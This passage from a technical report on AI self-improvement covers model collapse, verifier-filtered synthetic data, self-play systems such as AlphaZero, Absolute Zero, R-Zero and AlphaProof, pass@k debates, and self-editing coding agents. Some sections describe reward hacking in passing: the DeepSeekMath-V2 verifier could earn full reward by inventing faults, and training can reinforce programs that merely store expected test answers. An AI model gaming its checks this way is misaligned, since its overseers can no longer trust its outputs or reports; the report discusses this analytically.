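Under replacement, every generation adds as much error as the first, so the error after *n* generations is *n* × *E*₁. Under accumulation, the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives. Its noise moves the estimate 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error, which later generations inherit unchanged. The total is

*E*₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

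which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times *E*₁. After ten generations, the error is 10 times *E*₁ under replacement and about 1.55 times *E*₁ under accumulation.

More data explains only part of this. If the second model trains on twice as much data as the first, the third on three times as much, and so on, but each trains only on output from the model before it, the error reaches 2.9 times *E*₁ by the tenth model and keeps growing slowly.

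In this theory, accumulating data limits the damage but doesn't improve the model. After ten generations, the model has ten times as much data and is still worse than the first-generation model. Ten times as many real examples would have cut the error to about a tenth. A developer with no new real data would do best to stop after the first generation.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They trained each generation from scratch and had it generate a dataset as large as the original. The table shows the loss on held-out stories. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

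| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

When the researchers trained GPT-2 on as much text as under accumulation, but all of it generated by the latest model, its loss still rose to 2.18.

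The theory does not predict that loss will fall under accumulation. The most likely explanation is longer training, since the fourth model trained on four times as much text as the first. More training could still lower these models' loss considerably. When GPT-2 trained on a fifth of the stories, three passes through the data instead of one lowered its first-generation loss from 2.56 to 1.99. The "real" stories were themselves generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they probably had much less variety than human writing.

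Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. The error kept rising, though far more slowly than under replacement, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses. They could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them.

### How much harm a small synthetic share can do

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing real and synthetic data does not solve the problem. They also study linear regression, but they assume that the synthetic data follow a slightly wrong rule. With *n* examples in total and *n* much larger than *d*, the error is roughly

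σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²,

where *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² is the average squared difference between the values that the two rules give. More data shrink the first term but not the second. The error therefore levels off unless the synthetic share itself goes to zero.

Suppose σ² = 1, *d* = 100 and *c*² = 1, which the researchers class as very low quality. If 10% of the data are synthetic, the second term is 0.01. The first term falls to 0.01 at 10,000 examples, and after that more data can at most halve the error. If 1% are synthetic, the second term is 0.0001, and the first term falls to that size at a million examples.

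The paper's best-known claim, that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, is right in the sense that adding more data eventually stops helping. But in this example the lasting damage is one ten-thousandth of the noise variance, which few developers would notice.

The result depends on *c*² staying fixed. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory, synthetic data are wrong only because each model learned from a finite sample, so larger samples make the data more accurate. Here, the synthetic rule stays wrong no matter how much data there is. A model with a persistent misconception is closer to the second case.

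Dohmatob and colleagues also considered giving synthetic examples less weight. With plenty of data, the best weight for these examples approaches zero, and a developer must know which examples are synthetic to apply it. In their tests, even a moderate share of synthetic data made GPT-2 models improve more slowly as the amount of text grew. Based on their theory, the researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually.

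### One result, two verdicts

These papers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues in which synthetic images accumulated alongside a fixed set of real ones. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulation had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

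The regression theorem can be read in the same two ways. An error of 1.55 times *E*₁ is bounded, so the model has not collapsed under one definition, but it has under the other, because ten times as much data brought no improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues find that *Strong Model Collapse* defines collapse in two ways, as a catastrophic rise in error and as any rise at all. A small, fixed increase in error counts as collapse only under the second definition. They expect models trained on the web to avoid runaway errors but lose some rare content, though nobody knows how much.

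Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this reply comes from one side of the dispute. The distinction is still useful because most of the evidence for accumulation concerns average error, which could stay low even if a model stopped generating people with glasses.

### How much new real data is enough

Accumulating data without adding new real data leaves a permanent error. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out how much new real data is needed to remove this error. Their theory assumes that the real data follow a normal distribution, that each round adds a mixture of real and generated samples, and that the model trains on all the data so far without knowing which samples are real.

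Let *r*ₜ be the real share of the batch added in round *t*, and *b*ₜ that batch's share of all the data. The model converges to the true distribution exactly when the sum

*r*₁*b*₁ + *r*₂*b*₂ + *r*₃*b*₃ + …

grows without limit. With batches of equal size, *b*ₜ is roughly 1/*t*. Any fixed real share is then enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. The real share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly. A share of 1/log *t* works, while 1/√*t* falls too fast. By round 10,000, these schedules have reached about 11% and 1% real data.

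However, convergence can be too slow to be useful. If more than half of each batch is real, the error in the estimated mean shrinks at the same rate as with real data alone. If only 10% is real, halving the mean squared error takes 32 times as much data. At 1%, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. In simulations that began with 20 real samples, the error first rose by 25% when 10% of each batch was real and by 62% when 1% was.

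Identifying the real samples would help a lot. With a million samples, 5% to 10% of them real, training on the real ones alone was equivalent to having about 1,000 times as many real samples as training on everything was. Turgeman and Tirer also trained image models on mixtures, and the images improved at first whenever the mixture included any real data. When the real share was small, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict.

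*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) assumes that a learning method trained only on real data would approach the true distribution at a known rate, for a broad class of distributions rather than only normal ones. If real data make up a fixed share *r* of the data added each round, and all data stay in the training set, the distance from the true distribution after *t* rounds is at most of the order of *t*^(−*r*), or of the method's rate on real data alone if that is slower.

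With *r* = 10%, halving this limit takes 1,024 times as many rounds. This agrees with Turgeman and Tirer's factor of 32 for halving the squared distance, because halving a distance means halving its square twice, and 32 × 32 = 1,024. The agreement suggests that the slow rate is a general feature of such mixtures rather than specific to the normal distribution.

Wang and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the real data being representative. If the data have a fixed bias, the model converges to the biased distribution. Correcting the bias in later rounds can still lead the model to the true distribution if the corrections become accurate enough.

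A large initial dataset can partly replace new real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data avoids collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples only has to grow with a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. But the paper also shows that when those assumptions fail, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast, even with a method that would learn correctly from real data.

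### How accurate a verifier must be

Developers can also filter synthetic data with a verifier, which may be a person, a judge or an external check. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how many mistakes a verifier can make before filtering stops helping. In their theory, a model labels examples with one of two classes, a verifier accepts some of the labels, and a new model trains on those. With unlimited data, the new model learns the best possible classifier if the original model's error rate is below

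1/(1 + ψ/φ),

where φ is the share of right labels that the verifier accepts and ψ the share of wrong ones. Rearranging the formula shows that this is the same as requiring more than half of the accepted labels to be right.

The judge from the first worked example in this report accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Selection with this judge works when up to 75% of the answers it is given are wrong. For the judge that accepted 80% of wrong answers, the limit is 53%, barely above the 50% limit with no verifier. Above the limit, the new model learns to give the opposite of the right answer every time.

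A bare majority of correct labels is enough only because the wrong ones are scattered among them and cancel out. Yi, Liu and colleagues object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) that treating synthetic data as noisy labels leaves out the structure of a real model's errors. If a model gets every question of a certain kind wrong and the verifier accepts those answers, the next model will learn the error even if 90% of all accepted answers are right.

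Feng and colleagues tested the idea by training models to find the eigenvalues of small matrices (five numbers that describe each matrix), which a program can compute exactly. Their first model learned from 200,000 correct examples. A second model, trained on 10 million of the first model's unfiltered answers, did worse than the first, but when a perfect verifier filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The second model overtook the first once the verifier's limit in the formula reached about 0.65. That corresponds to accepting every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones, so even a rather poor verifier was useful.

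Checking synthetic data too strictly can increase a model's final error. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) assumes a verifier that knows the true values in a regression and accepts an answer if its error is at most δ. A smaller δ makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. When developers update only some of the model's weights, as they often do to save computation, the final error can fall and then rise as δ shrinks.

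The model's answers also need to vary enough that some are close to the truth even on questions it usually gets wrong. Otherwise, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already gets right, which teach it little. When all the weights change and enough answers pass, the squared error left over from the original model shrinks with the fourth power of δ divided by the size of the variation, so halving δ cuts it about sixteenfold. Repeated rounds can remove this error at a geometric rate, because the verifier measures every answer against the truth.

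### What repeated selection converges to

Most verifiers don't have access to the truth. Yi and colleagues studied one whose weights are slightly wrong, again in linear regression. The verifier accepts values close to those predicted by these weights, which they call its "knowledge center". The weights stay hidden, and the verifier only accepts or rejects each example.

A single round of filtering can make the model more accurate. It removes some of the random error that came from having few real examples, but it also introduces the verifier's bias. If the verifier is fairly accurate, the benefit is larger than the cost. Over many rounds, though, the influence of the original data fades and the model converges to the verifier's weights. In simplified form, the expected squared distance from those weights after *k* rounds is at most

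ρ^(2*k*) × (the distance at the start) + (sampling error),

where ρ is less than 1 and the sampling error vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Making the verifier stricter speeds up convergence but leads to the same place.

For example, suppose a model is learning a single number whose true value is 0. It starts at −1, and each round moves it a fifth of the remaining distance towards the verifier's centre, which is 0.3. After six rounds the model is at −0.04, very close to the true value, but after 20 rounds it is at 0.29. The verifier's approval kept rising throughout, even as later rounds moved the model away from the true value.

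*Spend Wisely* (2025) observed a similar rise and fall in performance in practice when it filtered synthetic data with a reward model and used the same amount in every round. Increasing the amount each round gave a steadier improvement, with some decline after very long training.

Yi and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits. They trained an image model on only 500 real digits, then repeatedly retrained it on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, its best score on a standard measure of distance from real images was 21.2, where lower is better. A model trained on all 60,000 real digits scored 17.6. But the verifier had also been trained on those 60,000 digits, so its selections passed on information from real data that the image model had never seen. When the verifier was trained on fewer real digits, the image model's performance plateaued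 early or declined.

The researchers also had to select the same number of each digit, because otherwise the easiest digits would have taken over the training set.

In 2024, Ferbach and colleagues studied a similar loss of variety with curated data, where people or a reward function choose which outputs the next model learns from. In Yi and colleagues' summary of the result, the model converges to the highest-reward outputs, so expected reward reaches its maximum while variety collapses.

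A calculation shows why the two go together. Suppose a model produces three kinds of image equally often, and users keep them in proportion to rewards of 3, 2 and 1. If each new model reproduces what users kept, the shares after five rounds are 88%, 12% and 0.4%. The average reward rises from 2 to 2.88, while entropy falls from 1.58 bits to 0.55. Each round raises the average reward by the variance of the reward divided by its average, so the gains end only when all remaining images have the same reward. The calculation assumes that users' preferences stay fixed and that no real images enter the training set.

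Keeping the old data doesn't prevent this loss. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital or bank that can compare synthetic records only with its own narrow set of real ones. In their theory, each generation keeps the samples closest to a single target and adds them to all the earlier data.

Without selection, accumulating data preserves variety well. For a normal distribution with 100 samples per generation, a formula cited in the paper gives an average long-run variance of about 98% of the original. With selection, the variance goes to zero and the mean moves to the target. The original real data can't prevent this because they make up a shrinking share of the total, while every new batch shifts the data toward the same target.

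The variance declines as a power law, *t*^(−ψ), where ψ is roughly the share of the spread that selection removes from each new batch. If ψ is 0.5, shrinking the variance tenfold takes about 100 times as many generations. This outcome depends on the verifier favouring one narrow target. Qiao and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions build a shared reference from all their data, which they can do without exchanging the raw records.

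### When the model is its own verifier

These selection theorems assume that the verifier's standard does not change with the model. If a model in Yi and colleagues' regression verified its own values, the verifier's centre would be the model's current estimate. The values vary evenly around that estimate, so the verifier would reject as many high ones as low ones and leave the average unchanged. The model would become more consistent but no more accurate, and nothing would correct it if sampling errors moved it away from the truth.

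A language model with a generation-verification gap can do better than this. If a frozen copy of the model acts as the judge, training has a fixed target that may be better than the starting point, though progress should stop once the model reaches it. If the judge changes too, the target moves, and none of these results shows whether it moves towards the truth.

Self-selection failed in one of Feng and colleagues' experiments and worked in another. On the eigenvalue task, the model's candidates often included an accurate answer, but the model couldn't pick it out. Its usual answer was accurate to within 1% on 20.2% of matrices. When the researchers generated 50 candidates for each matrix, the best candidate was that accurate on 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was that accurate on only 19.2%.

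Self-selection helped on news summaries. Llama 2 was trained on an eighth of a set of articles with human summaries, then wrote summaries for the whole set. Training on the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability produced a better model than the original, while training on a random selection did not. Selection by Llama 3, which wrote better summaries, worked no better than random selection.

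The researchers attribute the success of self-selection to the articles. The model chose which articles to learn from, out of a much larger pool than its original training set, and tended to choose ones that were easy to learn. It did not have to pick the best of several summaries of the same article, which is the kind of choice it faced with the eigenvalues. The extra articles brought new information into the loop, even though the model wrote every summary itself.

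Under the theorems about new real data, an answer is still synthetic even if the model has approved it. If a developer counted approved answers as real, the real share would look large while the training data moved towards the model's own preferences. To meet the theorems' conditions, a developer needs data that the model did not produce, such as new human writing or measurements.

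## Self-improvement with checks outside the model

An external check also brings in information that the model did not produce. Running a program or playing out a game can give a result that the model did not predict, and training can then correct the model.

Such a check can stay reliable as the model improves. A proof checker catches a subtle error as easily as an obvious one, whereas Song and colleagues found that a model judge is less effective when the generator is stronger. Checking an answer can also take much less computation than finding one. In an example from He and colleagues, a formula for an integral may be hard to find, but a program can test a proposed formula by evaluating it at a few points.

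This reliability covers only what the check actually tests. A stronger model may be better at exploiting whatever the check leaves out.

### AlphaZero: learning from who won

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. It started with the rules and a neural network with random weights. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's outcome.

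Before each move, AlphaZero runs a search. It follows promising lines of play, uses the network to assess the positions they reach, and spends more of its effort on moves that look good. The share of the search that each move receives is usually a better guide than the network's first impression. AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the game ends, then trains the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

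together with a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's estimate, *p*(*a*) is the probability it gave to move *a*, and π(*a*) is that move's share of the search. The first term teaches the network to predict results, and the rest teaches it to suggest the moves that the search preferred.

The search is a kind of self-judgement, because it relies on the network's own estimates. But if the network overrates a kind of position, games from such positions end worse than it predicted, and the results lower its estimate. The network can't influence how the result is decided. Checkmate means that a king is under attack and no legal move can save it, and a simple program can check this however strong the players are. Winning is also the actual goal, not a proxy that the network could exploit. In a match of 1,000 games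 against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

Self-play also gives the player an opponent that improves at the same rate. A language model has no such opponent for most tasks, so something else has to supply problems of the right difficulty.

### A model that sets its own programming tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had one language model both write problems and solve them, with the programming language Python as the check. Each problem is based on a program, an input and the resulting output. If the program doubles every number in a list, the input might be [1, 4] and the output [2, 8]. To solve a problem, the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from examples.

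The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on the input to get the true output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. Python then checks the solver's answer. When the solver has to find an input, any input that produces the right output is accepted.

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a right answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the solver's average success rate on the task:

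reward = 1 − *s* if *s* is strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise.

The formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task solved once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one solved half the time gets 0.5.

Training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's combined score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems written by people scored 48.6. Larger models improved more: a 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. The 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only coding tasks.

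Some of that increase probably came from abilities the model already had, since other Qwen models have improved a lot after training on very little. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points overall. The "zero" in the title refers only to the training problems, since the model had already learned from human text and code.

### What happens when a vote replaces the program

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, also let a model invent its own problems, but with no program to check the answers. They trained two copies of a model in turn. The "challenger" writes mathematics questions, and the "solver" answers each one ten times. If *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one, the challenger earns

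1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agreed, with the most common answer as the pseudo-label.

This design steers the system towards questions where a vote is least reliable. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, 79% of the pseudo-labels were correct after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The questions had become harder, as intended. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

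A separate analysis treated Gemini's answers as correct and continued for a fourth round. It also tested a version in which one model did both jobs. The mathematics score, an average over several tests, was about 43 before training.

| Round | Two models: labels right (%) | Two models: maths score | One model: labels right (%) | One model: maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 47.3 |
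| 2 | 56.2 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 33.8 | 43.9 |

With two models, the score rose until the third round, when more than half the labels were wrong, and then fell. Huang, Yu and colleagues doubt that wrong labels were the main cause, because a much smaller model started to decline when about 71% of its labels were still right. They suspect model collapse from training only on synthetic data. But this comparison is weak evidence against wrong labels as the main cause, because a small model may tolerate fewer errors. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, masking out the wrong labels was enough to prevent a similar fall. Correcting R-Zero's labels while keeping its questions would directly test whether wrong labels caused the decline.

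*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero "ungrounded" and Absolute Zero "grounded". But in tests by Huang, Yu and colleagues, R-Zero's best mathematics average for a 4-billion-parameter model was 49.9, against 46.4 for Absolute Zero, probably because R-Zero was trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code. A poor check on the right subject can help more at first than a perfect check on a different one. However, R-Zero's check becomes less accurate as the questions get harder, while the answers Absolute Zero gets by running Python stay correct.

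### AlphaProof: proofs checked by a computer

Mathematics can have a check as strict as Python's if problems and proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean.

A Lean proof can be built from tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network takes the current state of a proof as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left. A tree search tries the suggestions in Lean, which rejects invalid ones. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove them all, and the part with the longest proof determines the score.

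AlphaProof's network first learned from code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. The main training needed many more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. AlphaProof then repeated the following loop.

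1. The system picks a statement, favouring ones that are new or that AlphaProof solves only sometimes, and assigns it at random to be proved or disproved.
2. AlphaProof searches until it finds a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, or runs out of time.
3. The network trains on the steps of the successful attempts and ignores the failed ones.

Many of the translations were wrong. When experts examined formal versions of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), they found that only 60% were faithful to the original, and only a third of the combinatorics problems were. But these errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem can still be used for practice, and Lean can still check whether a proof of it is valid.

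At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the problems by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of computation on each. Together with a separate system for geometry, it scored at silver-medal level. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two later systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. One of them, AxiomProver, has also proved open research conjectures in Lean.

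### A trained checker for written proofs

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. Comparing final answers isn't enough to check them either, because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to check these proofs.

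Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier lists a proof's faults and predicts its score, and its reward is 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts'. However, a verifier can earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while listing faults that don't exist.

To close the loophole, the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and its rating multiplies the verifier's reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier itself provided those quality ratings, so part of the increase may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

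The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. Without special training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward is

0.76 × (the proof's score) + 0.24 × (the accuracy of its self-assessment),

where both parts run from 0 to 1 and the verifier and meta-verifier supply the ratings. A worthless proof earns nothing if the model calls it perfect, but 0.24 if the model describes its faults accurately.

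As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. The researchers had the verifier analyse each proof many times and used repeated meta-verification to check the faults it reported. A proof with enough confirmed faults got the corresponding low score, and one with none got full marks. These automatic labels entirely replaced the human ones in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

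The final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's grades.

For the hardest problems, the system revised its proofs until one passed 64 checks or it reached a limit. If the verifier has a 5% chance of noticing an error each time, 64 independent checks will catch it 96% of the time. More checks don't help if the verifier cannot recognise that kind of error. He and colleagues count this method as an external reward, as they did with the Countdown puzzles. But it too is self-judgement, in this case trained on expert labels.

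### 722 manuscripts, some with formal proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the Xena Project's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check. People have to check the remaining 400 or so by reading them.

OpenAI warned that results without a formal version might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. Each result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. An expert may need much longer than that to check a research paper, so a model can now produce mathematics faster than people can verify it.

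*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after the release. Lean rejects a proof that depends on a mathematical mistake, so if the errors were in the proofs, each paper must either have lacked code that Lean had accepted or have differed from what its code proved. Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of how many errors remain, because readers had hardly begun reading the manuscripts.

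For the papers with accepted code, readers can trust the proof but still have to check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. This is usually much less work than checking the proof.

### What a checker can miss

A formal statement can differ from the intended one in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A translator who forgets this could turn a true statement into a false one, or a hard problem into an easy one. AlphaProof's mistranslated problems were harmless as practice, but a proof of a mistranslated conjecture would not settle the original. During development, Hubert and colleagues tested new translations by having AlphaProof try to prove them equivalent to an expert's version, which works only where an expert has already written one.

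Software tests have a similar weakness because they cover only some inputs. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has a 90% chance of passing 100 random tests. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues expanded the test set of HumanEval, a popular collection of programming problems, by a factor of about 80, and models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. Training makes the problem worse because it reinforces any program that passes, including one that just stores the expected answers. Absolute Zero guards against this by showing the solver only half of the examples when it has to write a program, then testing the program on all of them.

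Many valuable tasks have no such check. Yang, Fu and colleagues mention creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by agents, where several outcomes may be acceptable and quality may depend on context or long-term effects. Even in programming, Absolute Zero excludes programs that involve chance, because their outputs vary. In mathematics, Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Hubert and colleagues regard mathematical taste as an open problem.

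Real text can sometimes replace a checker. He and colleagues describe methods that reward a model for correctly predicting the next word or passage of an existing document. The model cannot change the correct answer, because it comes from the document, and the methods can be used on any subject people have written about. But the reward measures how well the model predicts what someone wrote, which may not be true or good.

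### New abilities, or old ones more often?

Even with a perfect check, training can reinforce only the answers the model produces. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a batch of 32 attempts has a 28% chance of including a right answer to reward. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.3%. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or just makes its rare successes more common.

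Researchers study this with a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In practice, they usually draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones and estimate pass@*k* as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*.

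Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45% because it solves the first problem much more reliably. But its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with checked rewards did better than their base models on single attempts, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more of the problems. The researchers concluded that training had mainly made the models more likely to produce solutions the base models could already find.

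One objection is that a large *k* rewards lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them, so luck does not explain everything. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted a correct answer only if another model judged the reasoning correct too, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even at large *k*.

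Another objection is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed in every attempt. The improvement was largest where the base model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests pass@*k* still fell at large *k*. The two sides may therefore both be right about different tasks.

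Guessing cannot explain AlphaProof's results, because Lean accepts only complete proofs. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 steps of search. Hubert and colleagues found that earlier versions did not reach that level even with vastly more search. Training on easier problems probably taught the network steps it could combine on harder ones, which would let a model progress beyond problems it could already solve by luck. An earlier version might still have succeeded with even more search, since no finite number of attempts can rule that out.

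Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. He and colleagues argue that external rewards let a model go beyond its initial knowledge, while rewards based on confidence or voting do not. Rahman and colleagues' experiment with eight training problems suggests that much of the usual gain comes from abilities the model already had. The year's proofs of open conjectures show that trained systems can produce new mathematics, but they don't show whether the same models, given enough attempts, could have found those proofs before reinforcement learning.

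A model that rarely answers a problem correctly may already be useful to someone with a checker, because they can sample many answers and keep one that passes. Training the model to answer correctly more often then mostly saves computation. Without a checker, the user can't pick out the one right answer in 10,000, so making right answers more frequent can be as valuable as adding a new ability.

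## Agents that rewrite their own code and test the result

Evaluation supplies a training signal, and it also has to show whether a changed system is better than the one it would replace. This is easiest to study in agents that edit their own code. An agent here is a language model that can act, for example by running commands and changing files. The model's weights usually stay fixed, and the agent rewrites its harness, the surrounding software that contains its instructions, tools and working procedure. A bad edit can damage the code that makes the next edit, so the rule for deciding which edits to keep is very important.

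### Accepting only proven improvements

The strictest rule is to keep a change only after proving that it helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that follows this rule. Its initial program has one part that works on the task and another that searches for proofs. The machine starts from axioms, or statements assumed to be true, about its hardware, code, environment and a utility function that measures success. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs. If it proves that switching to a rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program alone, the machine switches. A rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

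The proof has to show that rewriting the program now is better than leaving it alone and continuing to search for something better. Schmidhuber could therefore show that any change the machine accepts is the best one available, given its axioms and resources.

Such proofs are rarely available. For a programming assistant, the axioms would have to describe a language model with billions of weights and the problems users will bring to it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool, which may help in one setting and confuse the agent in another, and nobody knows how to derive which will happen.

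Logic also limits what the machine can prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computation, the machine must pass up improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine has no general proof that a successor using the same axioms will reason soundly. It can still prove narrower claims, such as that a faster sorting routine gives the same output as the old one.

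Engineers routinely improve software by trying a change and measuring the result, without first proving that the change will help. This counts against Schmidhuber's reply that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either".

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with this kind of test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents. The archive starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and each round adds a new agent.

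1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

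The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent. The idea is that a change can lower the score at first and still make a later improvement possible. In the line of agents that led to the best one, the score dipped twice along the way.

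After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit parts of a file instead of overwriting it, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. These scores are low by current standards because the agents used models from 2024 and early 2025.

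The researchers also ran versions with one component changed. This table shows the best agent's score on the task subsets that the system used for selection.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edits the latest agent, no archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

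Without an archive the system made almost no progress, because each bad edit made the next one harder.

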